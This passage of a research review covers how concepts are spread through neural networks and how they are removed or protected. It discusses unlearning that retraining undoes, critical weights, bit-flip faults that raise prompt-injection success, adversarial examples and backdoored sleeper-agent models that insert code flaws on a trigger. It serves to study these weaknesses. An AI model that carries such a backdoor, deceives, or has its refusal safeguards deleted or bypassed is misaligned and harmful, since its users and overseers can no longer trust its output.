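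The studies agree less about where to intervene. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepGuard*, trained linear probes on each layer and found that signs of a vulnerability can be spread over several layers and become harder to detect near the output. They therefore trained models using information from several layers, and the share of programs that were both secure and correct rose by an average of 11.9% over strong earlier methods. This figure isn't comparable with Sandoval's 74%, because a model can reduce the amount of insecure code it writes simply by writing less code that works. The findings about where to intervene don't necessarily conflict, because a signal could be easiest to detect in the middle layers but easiest to strengthen in the final layers.

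Sandoval doesn't know how well the single-layer explanation holds for other models, or whether the vectors for different flaws would interfere when one program has several. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) says it is unclear whether steering for one type of vulnerability carries over to others. An attacker might also design requests to get around the steering, or use the same technique to make a model's code less secure, as Sandoval warns in *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool* (2026).

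### When other layers make up the loss

An engineer who removes the right part may still see little change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output from unrelated prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the answer. In one example, when they did this to layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more.

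Some late MLPs also responded to the ablation. They normally lower the score of the most likely answer, but after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The effect is named after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

Dropout seemed a likely cause, but McGrath and colleagues' model had trained without it, and they could only guess at another reason.

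Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads across several model families and sizes, on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, but ablating it lowers the final score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied a lot from token to token, and some ablations raised the score.

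They estimate that perhaps 30% of this repair comes from a scaling step. Before the readout, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so it is divided by a smaller number and everything left in it is scaled up. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, and the head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5, and if the scaling raises everything by 2%, the score becomes 14.79. The score has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other part of the model has replaced the head's contribution.

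*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes another way a model can seem to repair itself. Suppose one head adds 1.0 to a score and a later head always responds by subtracting 0.6. Ablating the first head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.4. The drop is small because the later head was already acting as a counterweight, not because it repaired the damage. In a task where the model had to choose the right name to complete a sentence, all seven heads that fitted the pattern under study were counterweights.

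To remove a concept, an engineer also has to find and remove any spare part that takes over after the ablation. If the score drops only slightly because of scaling or a counterweight, there is no spare part to find, and the small drop understates what the ablated part was doing.

### Removing deception ten times

In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) tried to remove deception, defined as giving a false answer when the prompt asked for one, from DistilGPT-2, a small language model with 82 million parameters. Kapelko trained sparse autoencoders on two of the model's MLP layers, using 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, then scored each feature by dividing its highest activation on the false statements by its average activation on the true ones.

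In each cycle, Kapelko switched off up to 50 of the highest-scoring features, then trained the model for five passes through the false statements. The deception score dropped after every ablation and recovered during every round of training, with no lasting decline over ten cycles. Meanwhile, the model got worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 41.5 to 56.5.

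Kapelko takes this as evidence that deception is distributed and closely tied to the model's general abilities. The experiment can't show that, because each cycle included training on deceptive text, and a model that had lost the ability entirely could have learned it again. The perplexity also rose mainly during this training, and repeated training on a narrow set of false statements could damage a model even without ablation. Kapelko acknowledges that the study needs a comparison that ablates random features.

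Another flaw is that the score compares a maximum with an average, so even a feature that behaves identically on true and false statements will usually score above 1. The score also measures how active features are rather than how often the model gives false answers.

### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Many unlearning methods train a finished model to stop giving certain answers while keeping its other answers the same. Training stops once the targeted answers change, whether or not the knowledge behind them is still in the model.

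Suppose a model can name the sport of 1,000 basketball players. Its earlier layers turn each player's name into a "basketball" direction, and its later layers turn that direction into the word "basketball". Unlearning could make the model fail on all 1,000 players by weakening only the last step, which they all share. But retraining it on 500 of them would restore that step, and the answers for the other 500 would probably return too. Hinton and colleagues saw a similar recovery in 1986, when retraining their damaged network on some words improved its performance on others.

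If unlearning had changed the lookup for each player instead, retraining on half of them would teach the model little about the rest, because a person's name is almost no help in predicting their sport. A fair test needs athletes from several sports, because otherwise a retrained model could do well by answering "basketball" every time.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) lists several cases in which removed knowledge came back. Patil and colleagues recovered the original answers to edited facts, both from the residual stream and by rewording the questions. Other teams restored unwanted knowledge or behaviour with a little retraining, and Xhonneux and colleagues did so using only material in the prompt.

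### Choosing the location by mechanism

Guo and colleagues suspected that output tracing, which picks the parts of a model that most affect the answer, was leading researchers to the shared last step. They tested this on facts about which sport 1,567 athletes play and on facts from the collection Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. They used two versions of Gemma and one of Llama, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

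For the sports facts, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, since these layers seemed to retrieve the fact. They compared changing these layers with changing parts chosen by output tracing, parts chosen at random, and the whole model. The main comparisons, except the whole-model one, changed the same number of weights. In each case, they trained the model to give a new answer for the selected facts while keeping its other answers and its general language ability.

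They then asked the questions in the original form and as multiple choice. They also retrained the edited models on the true answers to half of the changed facts and tested them on the other half.

Changing the lookup layers gave the most robust results. The old answers were harder to bring out with multiple-choice questions, and retraining on half the facts restored the other half slowly or not at all. Probes also showed that the information inside the model had changed. Using output tracing to choose which weights to change often worked no better than changing the whole model, and sometimes worked worse.

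This is consistent with Hase and colleagues' finding because they tested whether the model would give a new answer, which an edit almost anywhere could achieve. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old answer could still be recovered, and that depended on where the edit was made. Tracing the output usually identified the wrong location.

The method depends on knowing how the model does the task. Earlier research had already described the step in which models look up facts about athletes, but the researchers still had to analyse each model by hand. A broad skill, such as writing malicious software, may have no such step or many.

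*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes a newer, simpler way to choose what to change in an image generator. It compares each unit's average activity for a prompt containing the concept with its activity for an empty prompt. Units with a large enough difference count as part of the concept, and training then changes only those units. The test concepts include churches, parachutes and the style of Van Gogh. But a unit that responds to churches may not help to draw them, or may also help to draw castles.

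How much recovery matters depends on who has the weights. If a company runs the model on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune it, attackers can't retrain it. Suppressing the knowledge may then be enough, as long as it stays suppressed when attackers reword their prompts or add extra material to them. Anyone who downloads published weights can retrain them as often as they like, so developers of open models have more reason to leave dangerous material out of the original training, or to prepare the model during that training for the material's later removal.

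## Is a distributed concept harder to break?

If dangerous knowledge is hard to remove because it is spread widely across a model, a safeguard spread just as widely might survive faults and attacks. Whether it does depends on the threat. Hardware faults can damage a model at random. An attacker who can only send inputs can make small, carefully chosen changes to them, while one with access to the model itself can change its weights or activations.

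### One concept, one hundred neurons

Suppose a monitor reads a concept along a direction of length one that gives 100 neurons equal weight. Each weight is 1/√100 = 0.1. When the concept is present with a strength of 1, each neuron's activation is also 0.1, and the reading is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If one neuron fails and outputs zero, the reading falls to 0.99. If the concept depended on a single neuron, that neuron's failure would reduce the reading to zero.

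Now suppose an attacker can shift every activation by up to ε in either direction. A shift of ε in one neuron moves the reading by 0.1ε, so shifting all 100 can move it by 10ε. With k neurons the total is √k·ε, compared with ε for a single neuron. If ε is 0.1, the attacker can erase the distributed concept but weaken the localised one by only a tenth.

| What happens | Concept in one neuron | Concept spread over 100 |
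|---|---|---|
| One of its neurons fails | reading falls by 100% | reading falls by 1% |
| Attacker shifts each activation by up to ε | moves by ε | moves by 10ε |
| Attacker makes a change of total length ε | moves by ε | moves by ε |
| Independent noise of typical size ε | moves by about ε | moves by about ε |
| Attacker deletes the direction | reading falls by 100% | reading falls by 100% |

Distribution does harm only in the second row, and that result depends on several assumptions. The attacker's limit has to apply to each neuron separately, and the attacker has to coordinate the shifts, since independent ones mostly cancel out. Both codes also have to use the same total amount of activity. If each of the 100 neurons had an activation of 1, as the single neuron does, the reading would be 10, and a shift of 10ε would be no worse in proportion than a shift of ε in the localised code.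 The example also assumes that the attacker can set the activations directly. Someone who can change only the input usually can't move 100 neurons independently.

The advantage in the first row is also smaller than it looks. If 1% of a layer's neurons fail at random, both codes lose 1% of the concept's strength on average. A single selective unit usually isn't among the neurons that fail, as Gale and colleagues pointed out about dropout. Spreading the concept across many neurons replaces a rare total failure with a small loss that a monitor can probably tolerate.

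The last row matters most to anyone who publishes a model's weights, because deleting a direction, such as the one for refusal, takes one operation no matter how many neurons the direction involves.

### Does damage build up gradually?

Graceful degradation is the old name for the claim that a distributed network gets gradually worse as damage accumulates, instead of failing suddenly. Hinton and colleagues' small network behaved this way in 1986, and so did the image classifiers that generalised well in Morcos and colleagues' experiments.

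Large language models can also degrade gradually as they lose parts. *PIP* (2025) presents a method for shrinking models while keeping the parts that matter most, and reports results for OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The version with 6.7 billion parameters has a perplexity of 13.2 when intact. This rose to 15.6 with 12.5% of the model removed, 19.8 with 21.9% removed, and 35.3 with 31.2% removed. A version with 1.3 billion parameters degraded more, from 16.9 to 98.9 after losing 29.2%. These figures show that many parts of a model are dispensable, but not that all of them are, because the method avoids removing the important ones.

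Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that one of Llama-7B's about 7 billion weights is close to indispensable. When they set it to zero, the model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, which is roughly what guessing would achieve, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they kept that weight and set 7,000 other large weights to zero, including some that were larger, accuracy fell only to 69.2%.

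The critical weight doesn't seem to represent any concept. It helps produce one very large activation in an early layer, which stays in the residual stream at the same size and position regardless of the prompt. Among other things, the weight lowers the probability of very common words. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the large activation, average accuracy recovered to about 50%, so the activation explains a little under half of the damage.

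A concept can be spread over thousands of neurons and still depend on a single weight, just as every light in a house can depend on one fuse. Measuring how widely the concept is spread wouldn't reveal this dependence, because the measurement covers only the neurons that carry the concept, while the critical weight affects everything the model does.

### How common are critical weights?

Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three such weights, and the most in any model was six. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models in which the critical weights were already known. Perplexity rose enormously in all five. In OLMo-7B, an open research model, it went from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a four-option test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, since a model that can no longer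 write a sentence may still rank four given answers fairly well. Someone who checked for damage with a multiple-choice benchmark could therefore badly underestimate it.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested five models without known critical weights by deleting the largest weights, and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. This is weak evidence, though, because the critical weight in Llama-7B wasn't the largest, so the five models may have critical weights that the search missed.

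A model's design may affect how easily it breaks. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, tested four of these models and found critical single weights only in Qwen3-MoE. Training usually rewards such models for sharing the work among experts, and Wesel suggests that this stops any one weight from becoming indispensable. Qwen3-MoE balances the work over larger batches of text, which lets its experts specialise more. The source is a company blog post that used 570 test questions, and Wesel says a proper test of the explanation would cost too much. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that open models of this kind depend heavily on a very small number of experts, so they may be vulnerable to the loss of whole experts instead of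 single weights.

A function that depends on one weight can be spread over others. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting a critical weight from OLMo-1B and training a small patch to compensate. The patch recovered around 93% of the lost performance. It spread the function over a new set of weights rather than recreating the missing one. This is one informal experiment on one small model, but it suggests that developers could look for critical weights before release and train replacements.

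### Random faults in hardware

Setting a weight to zero is a fairly mild fault. Computers store each weight as a string of bits, and radiation or a worn chip can flip one. In a common 16-bit format, flipping one particular bit multiplies a weight of 0.02 by 65,536, to about 1,311. The argument for graceful degradation holds only if a damaged part stops contributing. If the part instead contributes tens of thousands of times too much, the 99 healthy neurons beside it can't compensate.

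*Rotated Robustness* (2026) simulated random faults in OPT-125M, a very small language model, by flipping about three in every 10,000 of the eligible bits. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials but rose above 100 in 26 (5.2%). In some of those 26 trials, flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce the failure.

The timing and location of a fault also affect the harm it does. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) simulated faults in three open models on 13 tasks. The models were most vulnerable while they processed the prompt and produced the first token of the answer. Steps that expand a vector into more dimensions reduced the effect of an error, and steps that compress it into fewer dimensions amplified it. This gives some support to the idea that spreading information out protects it. Huang, Di and Li propose generating the first token twice and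 comparing the results, a defence that adds little computation.

An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, so one output can affect later steps. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) compared more than 2,400 normal runs with over 4,300 in which they flipped two random bits in one randomly chosen weight. (The memory in modern GPUs corrects single flipped bits but not always two.) The flips lowered the accuracy of their main model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-27B, from 75.6% to 71.4% on a set of smart-home tasks.

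That average combines many harmless faults with a few severe ones. In 11.3% of the faulty runs on a second set of tasks, the model repeated a single token until it reached its output limit, and it never recovered. In 11.0%, it produced a malformed request to a tool, but it still completed about a quarter of those runs because it detected the problem and tried again. Other faults were harder to spot. The model wrote fluently and made valid requests, but used a wrong number or changed a transaction for no good reason.

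The most worrying result concerns prompt injection. Averaged over many faults, the success rate of these attacks barely changed, from 32.7% without faults to 32.5% with them. Rubey and colleagues then took one fault that had caused an attack to succeed and applied it to every task. The attackers' success rate rose from 31% to 43%, and from 57% to 92% in a simulated office chat system. The model's success at its ordinary tasks didn't fall, so an operator who monitored only those would have missed the damage. Because the researchers chose this fault for its effect, the result is little evidence of how often such faults happen, but it does show that damage to one weight in 27 billion can weaken a safeguard without reducing ordinary performance.

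An attacker would choose which weight to change rather than pick one at random. According to *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), published attacks on stored weights have degraded image classifiers, made safety-trained language models comply with harmful requests, and in one case planted a hidden behaviour by flipping a single bit. The practical defence is to detect the change. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat and Saif, 2025) presents a tool that locates the corrupted part of a model by comparing its outputs and activations with those of a clean copy. An operator with a clean copy can also compare checksums of the weights, which works however widely the model spreads its concepts.

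### Superposition and small changes to the input

Superposition offers one explanation of adversarial examples, such as the faintly altered picture of a turtle that a network classified as a rifle. In a toy network without superposition, the estimate of the first feature depends only on the first input, so the weights on the inputs are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). In a network with superposition, they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), because the features' directions overlap. An attacker can therefore change the network's estimate of the first feature by slightly altering many of the others, without altering the first.

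If we ignore the ReLU and assume that every feature's direction has a length of one, a change of total length r can move a feature's reading by at most r/√D, where D is the fraction of a dimension that the feature gets. A feature with a dimension to itself moves by up to r. A feature in a pentagon has two-fifths of a dimension, so it moves by up to 1.58r, which gives a squared error of 2.5r². The worst-case squared error is proportional to the number of features per dimension.

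Trained toy networks follow this pattern. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to extend the result to real networks because other good theories of adversarial examples don't involve superposition.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) took the idea further with toy networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased superposition and made the networks more vulnerable. They also tested the effect of robustness on superposition. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs paired with the right answers, made the networks more robust and reduced superposition. The ordinary network they examined in detail had about twice as much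 interference between features as its robust counterpart.

Even there, the amount of superposition didn't fully explain vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when the features settled into opposite pairs, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted. The arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis studied a real network, the image classifier ResNet18. Nobody can count the true features in such a network, so they measured how accurately a sparse autoencoder could rebuild its activations, assuming that less superposition makes this easier. The activations were easier to rebuild in versions trained against stronger attacks. Attacked images also activated more of the autoencoder's features than clean ones did, up to 2.8 times as many in the last stage. But Gorton and Lewis couldn't change superposition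 directly in a real network, so they couldn't test whether reducing it would make the network more robust. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that the indirect measure has confounds nobody has tested. Adversarial training might simplify the activations in some other way that also helps the autoencoder.

### Tests of the superposition explanation

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that training networks to resist attacks sometimes increases superposition. If superposition makes networks vulnerable, such training should reduce it. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted "effective features" from how evenly the features share the total activation. If four features each have a quarter of the activation, the count is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the count is about 1.2. Dividing the count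 by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

When the task had two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, the number usually fell, by as much as 60%. The smaller the network, the more likely it was to lose features rather than gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network becomes robust by adding features if it has spare capacity and by dropping them if it doesn't.

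This contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis but may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's results. Their ResNet18 had to sort images into 1,000 classes, which is a hard task for a fairly small network, and a loss of features would be expected under those conditions. Both studies depend on sparse autoencoders, whose features change with the training settings. Bereska and colleagues recommend using their measure only for comparisons.

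Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied the last layer of classifiers, where each class has a known direction, so they did not need autoencoders. In a synthetic task, they used these directions to predict the most damaging change to an input. Changes found by a standard attack matched the prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, each class had its own perpendicular direction, and none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded.

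Their account also explains why an attack on one network often works on another. When the features in the training data varied independently, each network arranged its classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. Strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks then transferred.

The relationship was weaker for real images. The researchers trained vision transformers to recognise ten kinds of object and measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted the attacks' side effects on the other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the last layer was squeezed into two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one per class, although attacks still succeeded. Increasing weight decay, which made the network use fewer of its dimensions, also raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 with the layer at full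 width. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and superposition may be the main one only in networks that are short of dimensions.

### Other explanations of adversarial examples

In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A picture has many thousands of pixels, and if an attacker shifts each one slightly in the harmful direction, the effects add up. The arithmetic is the same as in the hundred-neuron example, which had only one concept and no overlaps, so spreading a concept out can make it vulnerable even without superposition.

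Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the cause lies in the data, where some patterns predict the right answer on ordinary images but are so faint that a tiny change can reverse them. To test this, they altered images slightly so that a network misclassified them, labelled each image with that wrong class and trained a new network on them. The new network classified ordinary images far better than chance, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis think superposition can also explain this result, if an attack works by activating interfering combinations of circuits that are useful on ordinary images.

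Other researchers propose geometric explanations. In a space with very many dimensions, most inputs may lie close to one that the network misclassifies, even if such inputs are rare overall. The boundaries between classes may also be flat enough near real images for small changes to cross them.

The explanations lead to different advice. If overlap is the problem, a wider network or a better arrangement of its features could help. If the network relies on faint patterns, it has to learn to ignore them, and it will lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs however it arranges its features.

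*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to connect the two accounts. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features. Having fewer features reduced superposition, so the loss of superposition might be a side effect of dropping fragile features and not the cause of robustness. But the set-up made this outcome very likely, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and, at 80% sparsity, a typical attack was more than six times as large as the biggest value a weak feature could have. Elimadi accepts that the next step is to test real networks.

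### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In 2019 McGraw and colleagues found few examples of attacks on models themselves, but imagined an attacker publishing a model with hidden behaviour for others to adopt. Checksums can't detect this backdoor, because the model is already compromised when the customer receives its first copy. The customer has to find the backdoor inside the model, so it matters how concentrated the backdoor is.

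Early studies of image and speech networks found some backdoors in neurons that were almost inactive on ordinary inputs. In 2018, Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg removed such neurons and then briefly retrained the networks on clean data. In some cases this reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero while lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs by only 0.4 percentage points. They added the retraining because they had shown that an attacker who expected defenders to remove inactive neurons could plant a backdoor that survived the removal. The earlier backdoors were concentrated in these neurons partly because the attackers had not tried to prevent it.

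Language models show a similar pattern. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, then found that a linear probe on the activations could predict when the models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. They built the probe from generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, without examples of the trigger. One direction was therefore enough to detect the state that the backdoor produced. MacDiarmid's team warned that this might be a result of how Hubinger's team had trained the models, and that naturally arising deception might be harder to detect.

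In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that backdoors can be undetectable. Their first result covers defenders who can only send inputs and read outputs. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, and no such defender with realistic computing power can find an input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. Yet the trainer can slightly alter almost any input to get the output they want. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most of the internet already relies on.

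A defender who could read the weights might notice that backdoor, so the second result is more relevant here. It is a proof that, in certain simple networks with one layer of random features, a backdoor can remain undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that no computer can solve, in a reasonable time, some well-studied mathematical problems that also underlie newer forms of encryption.

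In these networks, a localised backdoor is no easier to detect than a distributed one. Calculating how evenly a network's weights are spread, training a probe and ablating neurons one at a time are all feasible computations. If any of them reliably told the backdoored network from a clean one, the proof would be wrong or the mathematical problem would be easier than cryptographers believe. The same reasoning rules out a general test that certifies a network as safe from adversarial examples, because it can be impossible to tell a robust network from one with a hidden weakness at every input.

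The theorem means that a clean inspection can't prove that a supplier is honest. It doesn't show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable, and nobody has proved the stronger result for large language models trained in the usual way. Rather than rely on inspection, a customer could ask for evidence of how the supplier trained the model, including where its random numbers came from, since the second kind of backdoor depends on the trainer choosing those numbers dishonestly. It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2024 how to do this with guarantees, although so far only for functions with a simple mathematical structure.

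## Can a network be trained to keep a concept in one place?

The methods described so far search a trained model for the place where training put a concept. Developers could instead choose the place before training. Ordinary training won't keep the concept there, because letting concepts share neurons usually lowers the error. Developers therefore have to add a restriction, which usually raises the error.

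### Choosing which weights learn from which text

Normally, every training example can change every weight. After the network makes a prediction, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates each weight's gradient, which is how much the prediction's error would change if that weight changed slightly. Training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, blocked some of those steps. In its simplest form, the method changes each weight w to

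w′ = w − η·m·g,

where g is the gradient, η sets the size of the step and m is a mask. If an example has a label saying that it belongs to the concept, m is 1 in a chosen part of the network and 0 everywhere else. The whole network still helps to make the prediction, but only the chosen part learns from the example. After training, developers can delete that part and, if the method has worked, the concept goes with it.

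In their main test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories. They tried to remove what it learned from the stories that mention forests or trees, which were about a fifth of the total. They added extra neurons to the model and sent them the updates from selected words in the forest stories. They then deleted those neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

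The obvious alternative to routing is filtering the labelled stories out of the training data. When every forest story had a label, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, and it kept this advantage after retraining on 64 forest stories. But routing also made the model worse at ordinary stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

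### Why unlabelled examples collect there too

Routing can outperform filtering even though both use the same labels. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled examples creates features in the chosen part of the network, and those features also respond to unlabelled examples of the same concept. Because they improve the predictions for those examples, less error remains for the rest of the network to learn from.

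Suppose, as a simplified example, that a concept requires a total strength of 1, with f in the chosen part of the network and r in the rest. Each update is proportional to the remaining error, 1 − f − r. Half of the examples are labelled and raise only f, while the other half raise f and r equally. So f grows twice as fast as r, and learning stops at f = 2/3 and r = 1/3. If the labelled examples were filtered out instead, the rest of the network would eventually learn the whole concept from the unlabelled half, giving r = 1.

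The split becomes more uneven if stronger parts learn faster. This can happen when a signal passes through two weights in a row, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. If f and r both start at 0.01 and grow in proportion to their current strength, f ends at about 0.9 and r at about 0.1.

One experiment suggests that a chosen part can also absorb related concepts. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues sent the updates for the token "California" to one entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Of all the tokens, the readout associated "California" most closely with that entry, but Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento also ranked near the top, although the researchers had not routed any of them. Adding a number to the entry made the model write about California. Such neuron-level localisation is rare in ordinary models, but the label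 did not fully determine what the entry learned.

### Removing Spanish and biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, introduced an improved version called selective gradient masking. The 2024 experiments had masked the signals passing backwards through a few layers, which disturbed the training of other weights and still let some updates reach them. The newer method calculates all the gradients normally and then sets the unwanted ones to zero, throughout the network. It treats three kinds of text differently:

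- Text labelled as the unwanted topic updates only the removable weights.
- Text that is clearly about something else passes through the network with the removable weights switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- All other text updates everything.

They first trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its knowledge of Spanish. The removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. To imitate a poor classifier, they left some of the Spanish unlabelled. With 20% unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the removable part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the information had leaked into the rest of the network. By the same measure, filtering leaks 100% of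 the Spanish it misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Filtering matched the new method at removing Spanish only when the labels identified all the Spanish text. Real labels are much less accurate. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but 56% of what it flags is harmless.

Their more realistic test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They tried to remove the model's knowledge of biology. A weak filter left out only the biology articles, while a strict one also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the share of training compute that each method in effect wasted. At 5%, an ordinary model would have reached the same error with 5% less compute, so a high figure is good for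 biology and bad for other subjects.

| Method | Biology | Related fields | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters improved general knowledge because the researchers kept the amount of training constant, so other articles replaced the missing ones. On these figures, the weak filter looks better, because it removed nearly as much biology and did much less harm to related fields. Shilov and colleagues argue that the comparison understates the risk of filtering, because larger models can learn a lot from a few dangerous documents that a filter misses. Their models were too small to test this on real dangerous capabilities.

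They also retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched an unfiltered model on biology. This took 350 steps after masking, the same as after strict filtering and slightly more than the 325 after weak filtering. It took only 50 steps after RMU, which tries to remove knowledge by corrupting a finished model's representations of it. Part of the masked model's resistance to retraining came from its being slightly worse in general. Compared with a filtered model that was equally weak on general knowledge, the masked model was about as resistant as the weakly filtered one, and some of its biology returned faster at first.

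A developer might want to keep the complete model for trusted users and give everyone else the version without biology. The standard settings are poor for this because, even before the deletion, the model was so weak at biology that an ordinary model would have matched it with 85% less compute. Looser masking reduced that figure to 30%, but it left more biology in the model after the deletion than either filter did.

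### One module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects. Their design, GRAM, has a large core that is always on and a module for each restricted subject, made up of a small extra MLP in each layer. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the core. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so a company could serve 16 versions of one model, which is close to the least privilege that security engineers want.

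At 800 million parameters, each version of GRAM matched a separate filtered model on both the subjects it kept and the subjects it lacked. Training five filtered models took five times as much compute as training GRAM. Across models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and ordinary models on the removed subjects widened with size, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of the filtered models. The researchers ran the 2- and 5-billion-parameter tests only once, and they tested for relearning with only about half a million tokens per subject, far less than a determined attacker could use.

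GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when labels were missing. The researchers scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same error on the removed subjects. When only half of the text had labels, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering 0.85. These scores are well above zero partly because general language ability also reduces error on the removed subjects. In an easier test on children's stories with perfect labels, a filtered model scored 0.65 on a topic it had never seen.

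A simpler method did almost as well when all the text had labels. The researchers trained a core model without the restricted subjects and then added a small set of LoRA weights for each subject. But performance generally fell when they switched on several sets at once, whereas GRAM's modules worked together.

### Experts without a speciality

Mixture-of-experts models are already divided into separate parts, called experts. In most of them, a small network called a router learns which experts to use for each token, and its training doesn't specify what any expert is for. Roland and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such routers don't reliably separate subjects into different experts.

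Giving every expert an equal share of the work doesn't make them specialise. If a router chose between two experts by tossing a coin, each would get about half the tokens, but neither would specialise. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) also reports the opposite failure, in which the router concentrates on a single expert. This happened in 17 of 25 runs when the router learned only from task error and could pick one expert at a time. A method that also used the experts' gradients reduced this to 1 of 25.

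DEMix, an older design, assigns an expert to each subject by label. Cloud and colleagues tested it on the forest stories by deleting the forest expert. When some forest stories were unlabelled, this lowered the model's error on forest stories instead of raising it. The other expert had learned from far more text, including all the unlabelled forest stories, so it was better at forest stories than the forest expert. Each story went to only one of the two experts, so the forest expert could not learn from the unlabelled ones.

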